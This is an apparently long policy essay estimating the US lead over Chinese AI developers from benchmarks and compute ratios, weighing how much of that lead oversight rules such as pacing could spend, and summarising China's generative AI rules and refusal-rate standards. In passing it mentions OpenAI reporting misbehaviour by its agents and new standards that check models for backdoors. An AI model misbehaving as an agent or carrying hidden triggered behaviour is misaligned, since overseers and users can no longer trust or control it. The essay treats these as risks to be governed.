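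The measured lag changes partly because of release dates. If a Chinese model matches an American one from five months earlier and no better Chinese model appears for three months, the lag grows to eight months before it falls again. Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in July, when Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared. By mid-September it was ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). An average over several releases is therefore a better basis for a law than the latest ranking.

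### Why Stanford found almost no gap

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index said the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed." Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* reports that the best American model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026.

That percentage appears to come from Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *AI Race 2026*, a free online guide (Tripathi 2026), lists ratings of 1,503 for the American model and 1,464 for the Chinese one. Arena ratings work much like chess ratings, where only the difference between two players matters. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would not change how often either model is expected to win, but it would reduce the gap from 2.7 to 1.6 percent.

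A 39-point difference in Arena scores means that users would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI reports almost the same preference for GPT-5 over GPT-5 mini, a smaller version. On Epoch AI's index, those two models are 5.8 points apart, which is about five months of progress at OpenAI's rate. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that a small gap in Arena votes can correspond to a lag of several months.

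A score gap from October has the same limitation. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that Chinese models trailed by 3 percent on the LiveBench tests, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Converting this gap into a lead in time would require the date when an American model first scored 81.1.

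Estimates of the lead in months also depend on which tests analysts use. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, less than a third of its lag on Epoch AI's index. Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of its index's weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which suited Kimi K3. The model did worse in research-level mathematics, where it trailed a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

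Stanford also reports that China leads in patents and research publications. These are poor measures of the lead, since neither shows when a model reached a given capability. Qian makes a similar point about electricity in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn the extra power into computing.

### Tests that developers can train for

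A developer can raise its model's scores by training for well-known tests, so private tests give better evidence of general ability. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing the results and included private ones, estimated eight months. The table shows some of CAISI's scores, in percent.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
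|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME, school mathematics | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| FrontierScience, scientific reasoning | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| SWE-bench Verified, public coding tasks | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| PortBench, private coding tasks | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public puzzles | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, cyber | 71 | 46 | 32 |

The coding results show most clearly that the measured lead depends on the test. DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public test and by 34 on the private one, PortBench. One possible reason is that DeepSeek was trained for the public test, but PortBench also tests a different task, translating whole programs into another language. In mathematics, all three models scored close to the maximum, so those tests could hardly show a lead.

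CAISI is part of a government with an interest in the result, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The article also notes that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while Artificial Analysis's index shows a fairly steady one. It is therefore less certain that the gap is widening than that China lags. CAISI did reproduce one of DeepSeek's reported scores, so it is less likely to have set the model up badly.

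A short backward-looking gap can hide a large difference in ability, as cyber tasks show. GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind American models by date, but it scored 21 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 57 percent for Mythos Preview. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. American models had improved very quickly in those four months.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a similar difference. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On ExploitBench, the best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 never did. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models without some of the safeguards that public users face, so the results compare the models' capabilities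 rather than what customers can get from them.

### Models that nobody has released

Every estimate above uses release dates, but developers have their models earlier. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its limited release. The lead in models that developers actually possess is:

actual lead = public lead + American holding time − Chinese holding time

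If American developers hold a model back for two months before release and Chinese developers hold theirs back for one, a public lead of seven months means an actual lead of eight. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by American developers could add about a month to the actual lead. How long Chinese developers hold models back is largely unknown. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that China may well have very good models that it keeps private.

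The example requirement's 60-day wait would shorten the US lead in publicly released models by about two months, even if American developers' internal models stayed just as far ahead. A government that judged the rule by public rankings alone would therefore overstate the harm.

### What compute ratios count

Other estimates start from chips. Published ratios of American to Chinese compute differ widely, mostly because they count different things:

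| Ratio | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 75 percent of advanced AI chips in 2024 | 15 percent |
| 7 to 1 | 72 percent of AI compute installed since 2022, by location | 10 percent |
| 10 to 1 | Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025 | Spending by MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined |
| 14 to 1 | 71 percent of AI compute, owned by five companies | Just over 5 percent, owned by all Chinese companies |

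The first row comes from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* and the others from Epoch AI's data. The Chinese share in the last row, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, leaves out smuggled chips. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, as Epoch AI estimates elsewhere, the ratio falls to about 9 to 1. But there are American owners besides the five companies. If Americans owned 80 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies 5 percent, the ratio would be 16 to 1.

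National totals are also a poor measure of the compute one developer can use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that much of the world's AI compute goes to other companies and purposes. AI Futures Project estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. It expected China to lag by only three to six months despite a fivefold difference in national compute, because China could concentrate its chips in a single project.

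The formula used to estimate the delay from the requirement also converts a compute ratio R into a lead of 12 × ln(R)/ln(g) months, where g is again the yearly growth factor.

| Compute ratio | Lead if g = 5 | Lead if g = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 | 12 months | 7.5 months |
| 10 to 1 | 17 months | 11 months |
| 16 to 1 | 21 months | 13 months |

Someone who infers a 13-month lead from a 16-to-1 ratio assumes that usable compute, including the gains from better algorithms, grows about thirteenfold a year. With fivefold growth, the same ratio gives a lead of about 21 months. Using a ratio of 10 to 1 instead of 9 to 1 changes the lead by less than a month.

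Most of these leads are longer than those measured in the tests. A seven-month lead corresponds to a ratio of only 2.6 to 1 at g = 5, or 4.5 to 1 at g = 13. Chinese developers seem to make up for much of their chip shortage, partly by copying American methods and partly through distillation. The United States may also use its extra chips in ways that tests of the best model don't measure. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that China would probably match American models on benchmarks that year, while the United States would keep a large advantage in total computing capacity. That capacity lets American companies run more copies of a model and serve more customers.

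### A range for planning

For decisions at the end of 2026, a reasonable range for the public lead is four to nine months, with seven as the central estimate. The lower half of the range deserves more weight if being overtaken would be very harmful. Estimates based on chip ratios should not extend the range, because they have so far exceeded the measured gap.

If a Chinese model matched an American model less than four months old on private tests of several skills, that would justify lowering the estimated range for the US lead. Good evidence that China has stronger unreleased models would also justify lowering it, but a single high place in a public ranking would not.

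The range should rise if the next few Chinese releases each match American models at least nine months old. The tighter limits on chips and distillation make this plausible, but their effect may take several months to appear in new models. Delayed releases, such as the one Tom's Hardware reports for Zhipu AI, are an early sign, but they should count for less than test results because the company could also be holding back a better model.

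## Deciding how much of a lead can be spent on oversight

A country with a seven-month lead could use some of that time for oversight and still be ahead. How much it can use depends mainly on how its rival responds and whether the rival needs the leader's models to make progress.

### Amodei's constraint

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

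Amodei also accepts that democracies cannot slow down by more than their lead. If American companies did, Chinese projects could move ahead, which he regards as a significant national security risk, according to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that his November essay put American developers rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The lead alone is therefore too short to provide the year or two he wants. He proposes tighter chip controls, which he thinks could widen the lead over three to five years, and limited agreements with China.

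Amodei stated the constraint more cautiously in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. He suggested that a country two years ahead might spend six months, a quarter of its lead, on safety. A quarter of a seven-month lead is less than two months, so by that standard the example requirement would use up too much of the lead.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities matter, how large the lead must be and how a slightly better model would result in military domination. These are fair questions, since the measured lead already varies a lot by skill. Falling slightly behind would probably do limited harm by itself, but it would be much more serious if the best models could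 speed up the development of their successors.

### Subtracting the example requirement from the lead

The example requirement delays each model by about 2.8 months if compute grows fivefold a year. If Chinese developers carried on at the same speed, a seven-month lead would fall to 4.2 months. The table shows how many months would remain for other starting leads and other versions of the rule. Its last two columns use the less favourable assumption that losing a tenth of compute slows progress by a tenth.

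| Lead before the rule | 10 percent of compute only | Full requirement | Slower progress, after two years | Slower progress, after four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.2 | 1.2 | −0.4 | −2.8 |
| 7 months | 6.2 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 months | 8.2 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 11.2 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 5.2 |

A delay that stays at 2.8 months is shorter than even the four-month lead at the low end of the planning range. But a rule that keeps slowing progress would use up a four-month lead in 20 months and a seven-month lead in a little over four years. A legislator who is unsure how long the lead is should therefore worry most about whether the delay keeps growing.

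These figures are for the public lead. The actual lead would fall by only 0.8 months, because developers could use their new models during the 60-day wait.

### When race models predict that a rival will exploit restraint

Subtraction assumes the rival doesn't change its behaviour. Game theorists have instead built models in which each side chooses how much safety to give up for speed. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential one, *Racing to the precipice*, in 2016.

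In the model, each team picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team whose capability minus s is highest wins. A safe win is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth s(1 − W). The follower gains nothing by overtaking as long as:

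s ≤ Δ / W

For example, if complete safety would set the leader back ten months and it is seven months ahead, Δ is 0.7. The leader can then maintain 70 percent of complete safety when the winner takes everything (W = 1), and complete safety when W is 0.7 or less. This is close to Amodei's constraint, but adds that a leader can maintain more safety when losing would be less of a disaster for its rival. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when there are more teams or when teams know more about one another's progress.

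*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work by Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager supports part of this picture. Rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level, and the temptation weakens as the winner's advantage shrinks. A requirement that left the United States only a month ahead could therefore lead China to take more risks while it was still behind.

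Roussel and colleagues give each country a simpler choice, to race towards artificial superintelligence or to pause. They define superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. Most of them are at KU Leuven, and two have positions at the Future of Life Institute, which published a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. In their model, a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that harms both countries, while one that pauses and still wins does so safely. The result depends largely on C, the harm from that catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win.

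| Outcome | What the countries do | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both consider a catastrophe too costly to risk |
| Trust | Both pause or both race | Each prefers a joint pause but will race if it expects the other to |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | The leader expects to win anyway, while the follower sees a chance to overtake |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears being overtaken more than it fears a catastrophe |

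### A worked example of exploited restraint

The expected payoff for either country in this model is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

Here, s is the country's own safety level and r is its rival's. Each equals 1 if that country pauses and 0.85 if it races. Suppose the winner takes everything (W = 1), a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), and the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning if both countries make the same choice. Suppose also that racing against a paused rival multiplies a country's odds of winning by about 2.1, the value the preprint's formula gives when its uncertainty parameter is 0.2.

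If only the follower races, its chance of winning rises from 20 to 34.6 percent, and its payoff is 0.346 × (0.85 − 0.15) = 0.24. The table gives the leader's payoff first in each cell.

| | Follower pauses | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.24 |
| Leader races | 0.63, −0.03 | 0.53, 0.02 |

The leader does better by pausing and the follower by racing, whatever the other does. This outcome is called Subversion, and it is the one that opponents of unilateral oversight fear. But if C rises to 2, the follower's payoff from racing alone falls to 0.19, slightly less than the 0.20 it gets from pausing, so both countries pause. The outcome changes at a C of about 1.8. If the countries were evenly matched with C = 1, the outcome would be Trust.

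In this model, whether China would exploit American restraint depends on how bad Chinese leaders think a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see such a loss as very harmful, but they offer little evidence about views in Beijing. They rely mostly on open letters, American opinion polls and actions by Western governments, including a 2023 order by President Biden that his successor rescinded.

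The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and its choice between racing and pausing completely is a poor fit for the example requirement. The researchers suggest adding an intermediate option, which they expect to be rational only in a narrow range of cases. Their model also treats the race as a single decision and assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It assumes that both countries would suffer from a catastrophe whichever of them caused it. Each country therefore expects the same harm whether it races or waits, so the fear of arriving second decides its choice. Restraint looks better in the preprint because a country that pauses there lowers the danger. Whether an oversight method works therefore matters to the strategic argument as well as the technical one. Officials may not weigh these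 risks so carefully, however. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

### Forethought's case that the real advantage is compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the important American advantage is in compute, at about 9 to 1, and that the few months by which American models lead are the wrong thing to protect. He assumes the government would pace development by limiting the compute developers use for research, while they continue to sell and use their models.

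More compute allows more experiments and, as AI improves, more automated researchers. Parrack estimates that one leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times faster at equal capability. These figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. The American developer could therefore match its counterpart's speed with under a third of its own chips, or use twice the counterpart's compute for research and still increase its lead.

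By the same relationship, diverting 10 percent of a developer's compute would slow its research by about 5 percent, so the slower-progress version of the example requirement would add about 0.6 months of delay a year instead of 1.2.

The rest of the compute would be available to the economy and the armed forces. Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much left for everything else as China. This assumes that the United States matches the amount only once. If three American developers each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 15 to 1, which hardly affects his argument.

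Parrack also thinks pacing may not slow development much overall. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Slower development would also give companies time to protect their models against theft. He considers this protection essential, because a rival that can steal the weights could take most of the lead overnight.

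He considers three objections to the compute argument:

- **China might pool its compute while the United States could not.** OpenAI probably has no more advanced compute than China as a whole, so a single Chinese project could match it, but only by taking chips from nearly every other use. American companies could respond by shifting chips from products to research, although cooperation between them would probably need government support because of competition law.
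- **Export controls might fail during the slowdown.** If a developer's advantage fell from 3.5 to 2 times the compute, its research would be about 1.4 times as fast instead of 1.9. A fixed limit on research compute would then become dangerous. A limit set at twice the Chinese level, which is one of Parrack's suggestions, would rise as China acquired more chips, provided that American officials could measure Chinese compute accurately.
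- **The United States might lose its lead by accident.** With research 1.9 times as fast, it would make up a three-month deficit in about 3.3 months. However, that speed assumes equally capable models, and a China that had moved ahead would have better ones to help with its research.

The figure of 1.9 also implies that the American lead should grow by almost 11 months a year, but measured leads have stayed at around seven months on average since 2023. Either the estimate is too high, or Chinese developers make up most of the difference by learning from American ones.

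### ChinaTalk on compute limits and release delays

A December 2026 ChinaTalk analysis of how Chinese AI would respond to an American slowdown concludes that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think. This strengthens the case for regulating without waiting for an agreement with China.

The analysis puts Chinese models six to seven months behind on average, and adds about two months to allow for models that American developers keep to themselves. Without American work to follow, Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind. This builds on an IFP estimate that the American compute advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of those months through adversarial distillation (distillation without the model owner's permission).

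ChinaTalk calls the broader effect "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. Besides distilling models, followers can adopt methods that have already worked, steal secrets, or buy training data and test environments after prices fall. A developer that waited until these materials cost a tenth as much could get the same training results as an otherwise identical developer that bought them earlier, for far less money.

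The analysis then compares two kinds of policy. Limits on inputs or methods, such as a cap on compute or on the use of AI for AI research, would use up a substantial part of the lead but probably not all of it. Each step in capability requires several times more compute than the last, so a developer can give up a large share of its chips without falling far behind. Even so, losing half its compute could set a developer back by as much as 5.2 months, leaving less than two months of a seven-month lead.

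The delay caused by limits on AI-assisted research is harder to estimate. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. If a new model made research 20 percent faster, a developer that kept using the old model for 90 days would lose about 15 days of progress. If the new model doubled research speed, the developer would lose 45 days.

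Alternatively, a government could let developers keep building but make them hold finished models back for longer. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the actual lead and possibly widen it, because followers would have fewer new models to learn from. If learning from American models is worth about six months of progress and American developers delay their releases by six months, Chinese developers lose roughly six months of new material. ChinaTalk does not regard this as pacing, since capabilities inside the companies keep growing. A government could combine the delay with limits on inputs. American developers would lose some revenue, but ChinaTalk does not assume that their customers would switch to Chinese companies.

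The example requirement uses both approaches. Its 10 percent share slows development by 0.8 months, and its 60-day wait delays only the release, so the total release delay is 2.8 months. If a share k of that delay passes on to Chinese developers, it would slow Chinese models by 2.8k months. The table starts from a public lead of seven months and an actual lead of nine, which includes ChinaTalk's extra two months.

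| k | Delay to Chinese models | Public lead | Actual lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 4.2 months | 8.2 months |
| 0.5 | 1.4 months | 5.6 months | 9.6 months |
| 1 | 2.8 months | 7.0 months | 11.0 months |

The requirement would increase the actual lead if k were above 0.29. This assumes that Chinese developers cannot obtain the unreleased models in some other way, and that American developers can use them during the wait. If the rule also barred internal use, much of the gain could disappear.

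### Does Chinese progress depend on American progress?

Nobody has measured k. ChinaTalk found that drafting closes about half the gap, but a follower could keep learning from older models and published research for some time, so an American delay would not necessarily slow China by half its length.

The delays at Chinese developers in late 2026 are the most direct evidence. According to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Z.AI (Zhipu AI) missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. But new American limits on foreign data centres took effect the same month, and Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models, so we cannot tell from the delay how much each of these mattered.

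Chinese companies dispute the importance of copying. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to original changes in the model's architecture. Z.AI built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. Both companies have reason to emphasise their own work. ChinaTalk, however, cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who argues that developers with little compute are unlikely to find better algorithms faster than those with plenty. Astral Codex Ten also predicts that most advances will spread quickly between the two countries.

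Chinese developers' dependence on American models probably varies with the type of model they are building. In *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that safeguards against distillation mainly affect post-training for intermediate releases. Flagship models also need large pretraining runs, which depend more on access to chips. A delay in American releases might therefore slow intermediate Chinese releases within months but have less effect on the next flagship.

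ChinaTalk thinks Chinese developers have copied most in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software with little help. Developers can hide a model's reasoning, but customers can still see the code it writes and many of its actions. Chinese models are also closest to American ones in agentic coding, which makes an average lead of seven months less reassuring, because coding is the skill most useful for automating AI research.

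A pause by a single company is unlikely to leave followers with much less to study. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so Chinese developers still had new American models to study while Anthropic held its own back. A law that delayed every developer would better test whether delay slows followers. The newsletter essay *America First* suggests that coordinated pacing of this kind could slow open models elsewhere and keep American companies ahead, but its author calls the idea speculation.

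Copying also becomes less useful as the follower gets closer. A Chinese developer could nearly match American methods by copying, but would need its own advances to move ahead. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore considers the American lead larger than Amodei does, especially if the concern is that China would then push the frontier forward itself.

### The case against spending the lead

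A delay could set a developer back much further if AI begins to do most AI research. Suppose the first model to reach a certain level triples the speed of research. A developer that reaches that level seven months before its rival makes the equivalent of 21 months of progress at the old speed before the rival reaches it. If a delay of 2.8 months cuts that lead to 4.2 months, the developer makes only 12.6 months of progress, a loss of 8.4 months.

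*The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness (2024), predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage. It says every month of lead will also matter for safety, because countries in a close race through a period of very rapid progress would have no time for caution. This is a good reason to keep some of the lead in reserve for that period, but the reserve only helps safety if the leader is willing to use it.

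Having less compute would limit what a Chinese developer could do with a small lead. By Parrack's figures, a Chinese developer with equally good models would do research at about half the speed of its American competitor. But if it alone had a model that tripled research speed, it would progress about 1.6 times as fast. The American advantage in compute is therefore reassuring only if any Chinese lead in capability stays small.

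That advantage could also shrink. In a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic argues that Chinese developers are close behind partly because of loopholes in export controls, and that they are limited mainly by compute, not talent. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at near-Western performance. If it can, an American government that had counted on chip shortages would have a smaller lead to spend on oversight than it expected.

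It may also be difficult to reverse a slowdown in time. Officials would have to test a new Chinese model, lawmakers would have to change the rule, and developers would then have to train a better model. If these steps took 13 months, a rule that slowed progress by a tenth would shrink the lead by another 1.3 months before the change had any effect. That is a large loss from a lead estimated at four months. Letting the regulator suspend the rule would save time, but it would also give developers a reason to exaggerate Chinese advances.

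Opponents of pacing identify real dangers, but their argument is weaker against a fixed delay of 2.8 months than against a slowdown that accumulates and has no provision for ending it. thezvi also points out that a government can restrain China in other ways, such as chip controls, while requiring its own developers to take reasonable precautions.

### Spending the lead early or saving it

Using part of a lead early gives researchers time to develop oversight methods before they need them. It can also protect the rest of the lead if developers use the time to secure their models, since a lead helps little if someone later steals the weights. The effect of delaying a single model shrinks as the supply of chips grows, so the developer may have recovered by the time more dangerous models arrive.

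The case for saving the lead is that a month of checks may prevent more harm when models are more capable. In Amodei's view, a pause in 2023 would have used up time on models in which researchers could not have observed the problems they now worry about. But if research has sped up, a later delay also gives up more progress. In the example above, a one-month delay after the threefold increase loses as much progress as a three-month delay before it. Saving is therefore worthwhile only if a month of safety work after the increase reduces risk by more than three times as much as a month before it.

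Roussel and colleagues expect a multi-round version of their model to favour pausing until further safety work brings less benefit than getting ahead of the rival. A regulator could apply the same test at each stage, but it would need estimates of both benefits, and current safety research does not provide precise ones.

A practical compromise would be to require the 10 percent share of compute now and apply the 60-day wait only to models that exceed a capability threshold. With a four-month lead, the compute share alone would leave 3.2 months, and adding the wait would leave 1.2 months. Developers could release less dangerous models without the two-month delay.

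The threshold would have to account for how much a model can help with AI research, because otherwise a developer could use a dangerous model internally while waiting to release it. Extending the wait to internal research would prevent this, but it would also shorten the actual lead, which an ordinary release delay does not do. A legislator would therefore need to reserve the stricter rule for models whose use in research was itself a serious danger.

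## Reading China's generative AI rules as a training requirement

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) to the Chinese public have had to follow rules about their training data and their models' answers. The government adopted these rules while Chinese developers were trying to catch up with American ones, so the rules are a useful test of whether a country that is behind in AI will still burden its developers with oversight.

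### What the Interim Measures require during training

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) took effect on 15 August 2023. Seven agencies issued them, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates and censors the internet. Four articles affect how a company builds its model:

- Article 4 bans content that conflicts with "Core Socialist Values", such as calls to overturn the socialist system. It also requires measures against discrimination when companies select data and train models.
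- Article 7 covers both pretraining and later training. Companies must use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. They must also take effective measures to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse.
- Article 8 requires clear rules, staff training and spot checks when people annotate training data.
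- Article 14 requires a company that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities.

Under Article 17, services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the government. Chinese filing systems have traditionally only kept records, but Sheehan finds in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that the distinction between filing and licensing is becoming less clear for algorithms. Inspectors can ask where training data came from and how the company annotated it. Regulators can suspend a company's service if it refuses to correct violations.

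Article 2 exempts organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a frontier model and use it for its own research without following the Measures. A rule triggered by sale has the same gap, but in the Chinese text it is explicit. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* adds that services built for use within an organisation or industry are exempt.

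The rules give foreign competitors little advantage inside China, because Article 20 lets the authorities block foreign services that do not comply. Chinese developers therefore do not lose domestic customers to unregulated American chatbots.

Article 12 required labels on generated images and video, and the government added more detailed labelling rules in 2025. Its rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026.

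### How the government softened the draft

The CAC had published a stricter draft in April 2023, which DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) translates in full. Three months later, the final text was easier to comply with in several ways:

| Subject | April draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Companies must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
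| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Companies must take measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Retraining after a violation | Within three months | No fixed deadline |
| Security assessment | All public services | Services that could influence opinion or mobilise people |
| Fines where other laws set no penalty | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None |

The retraining deadline would have been the most direct burden on training. A company that kept finding banned content could have collected the cases and retrained once every three months, but it would still have had to retrain each model it supported four times a year. The China Project notes that companies would have had to retrain older models as well, and that the burden on open-source developers would have been particularly high. Han Kun Law Offices (2023) doubted that the requirement was workable, because developers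 struggle to trace banned content to its origin and to train a model not to produce it again.

The change in scope is less clear. In DigiChina's translation, the draft covers research and development as well as public services. However, the Chinese sentence can also be read as covering only development meant to serve the public, so the exemption in the final text may have clarified the scope more than it narrowed it.

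The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) attributes the softer text largely to competition and a weak economy. ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind, and American chip controls seemed to threaten their ability to catch up. Economic growth had fallen to 3.1 percent in 2022. Chinese scholars proposed specific changes to the draft, and the technology company Baidu quietly lobbied for similar changes. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, became the second signatory of the final text.

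These critics had an established way to influence the CAC. Sheehan explains that the regulator has limited technical expertise and may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, some of whom write parts of it.

Public statements from the time also put growth first. Article 3 of the Measures gives development and security equal weight and promises "tolerant and cautious" regulation. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan went further, titling an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." Wang Peng, quoted in Securities Daily, described the Measures as a framework to help companies bring products to market. More recently, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told The New York Times, in *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*, that China does not want strict rules, especially binding legislation.

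Competition probably does not explain every change. No developer could have guaranteed that a chatbot's answers would always be true, so the CAC would have had to rewrite that duty even without an American rival. The broader pattern described by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is better evidence that competition matters. Chinese leaders tightened control over technology companies between 2020 and 2022, when they thought the country had largely caught up in AI and the economy was strong enough to absorb the disruption. They loosened that control after ChatGPT appeared, and also delayed a comprehensive AI law.

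### Testing the data and the answers

In February 2024, TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards, issued the numerical standards for models that the Measures lack. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003, 2024) explains how a company should assess its service before filing.

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Standard |
|---|---|---|
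| Each source of training data | Not fixed | No more than 5 percent illegal or "unhealthy" information |
| All training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| All training data, with software | 10 percent of the data | At least 98 percent acceptable |
| Answers to questions designed to expose risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95 percent refused |
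| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5 percent refused |

An item is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of socialist values, including separatism, terrorism, obscenity and false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, and most of the others concern commercial wrongdoing or harm to people's rights.

The company writes its own bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it about once a month. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other risks. The company must also run the answers through keyword filters and classifiers (models that sort content into categories), and at least 90 percent of the answers must pass each check.

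The refusal tests are hard to pass by blocking sensitive subjects altogether. The questions a model is expected to answer must include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, as well as subjects such as gender and health. A chatbot could therefore fail by refusing every question about Chinese politics, and it could also fail by answering everything.

A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to distinguish a model slightly above the pass mark from one slightly below it. A model that gives acceptable answers to 88 percent of questions would pass a single check only about 3 percent of the time, while a model at 92 percent would pass about 99 percent of the time. The greater weakness is that the company chooses the questions and may run the assessment itself. Three responsible managers must sign the report. A company that misses a requirement can still submit the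 report if it explains why and says how it will comply.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) keeps the numbers in the table but moves several of them, including the refusal rates, into an appendix of reference methods. It also adds checks for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger can activate. TC260 had told companies to take measures such as suspending service after a user made three banned requests in a row or five in a day, but the new standard lets companies choose the number.

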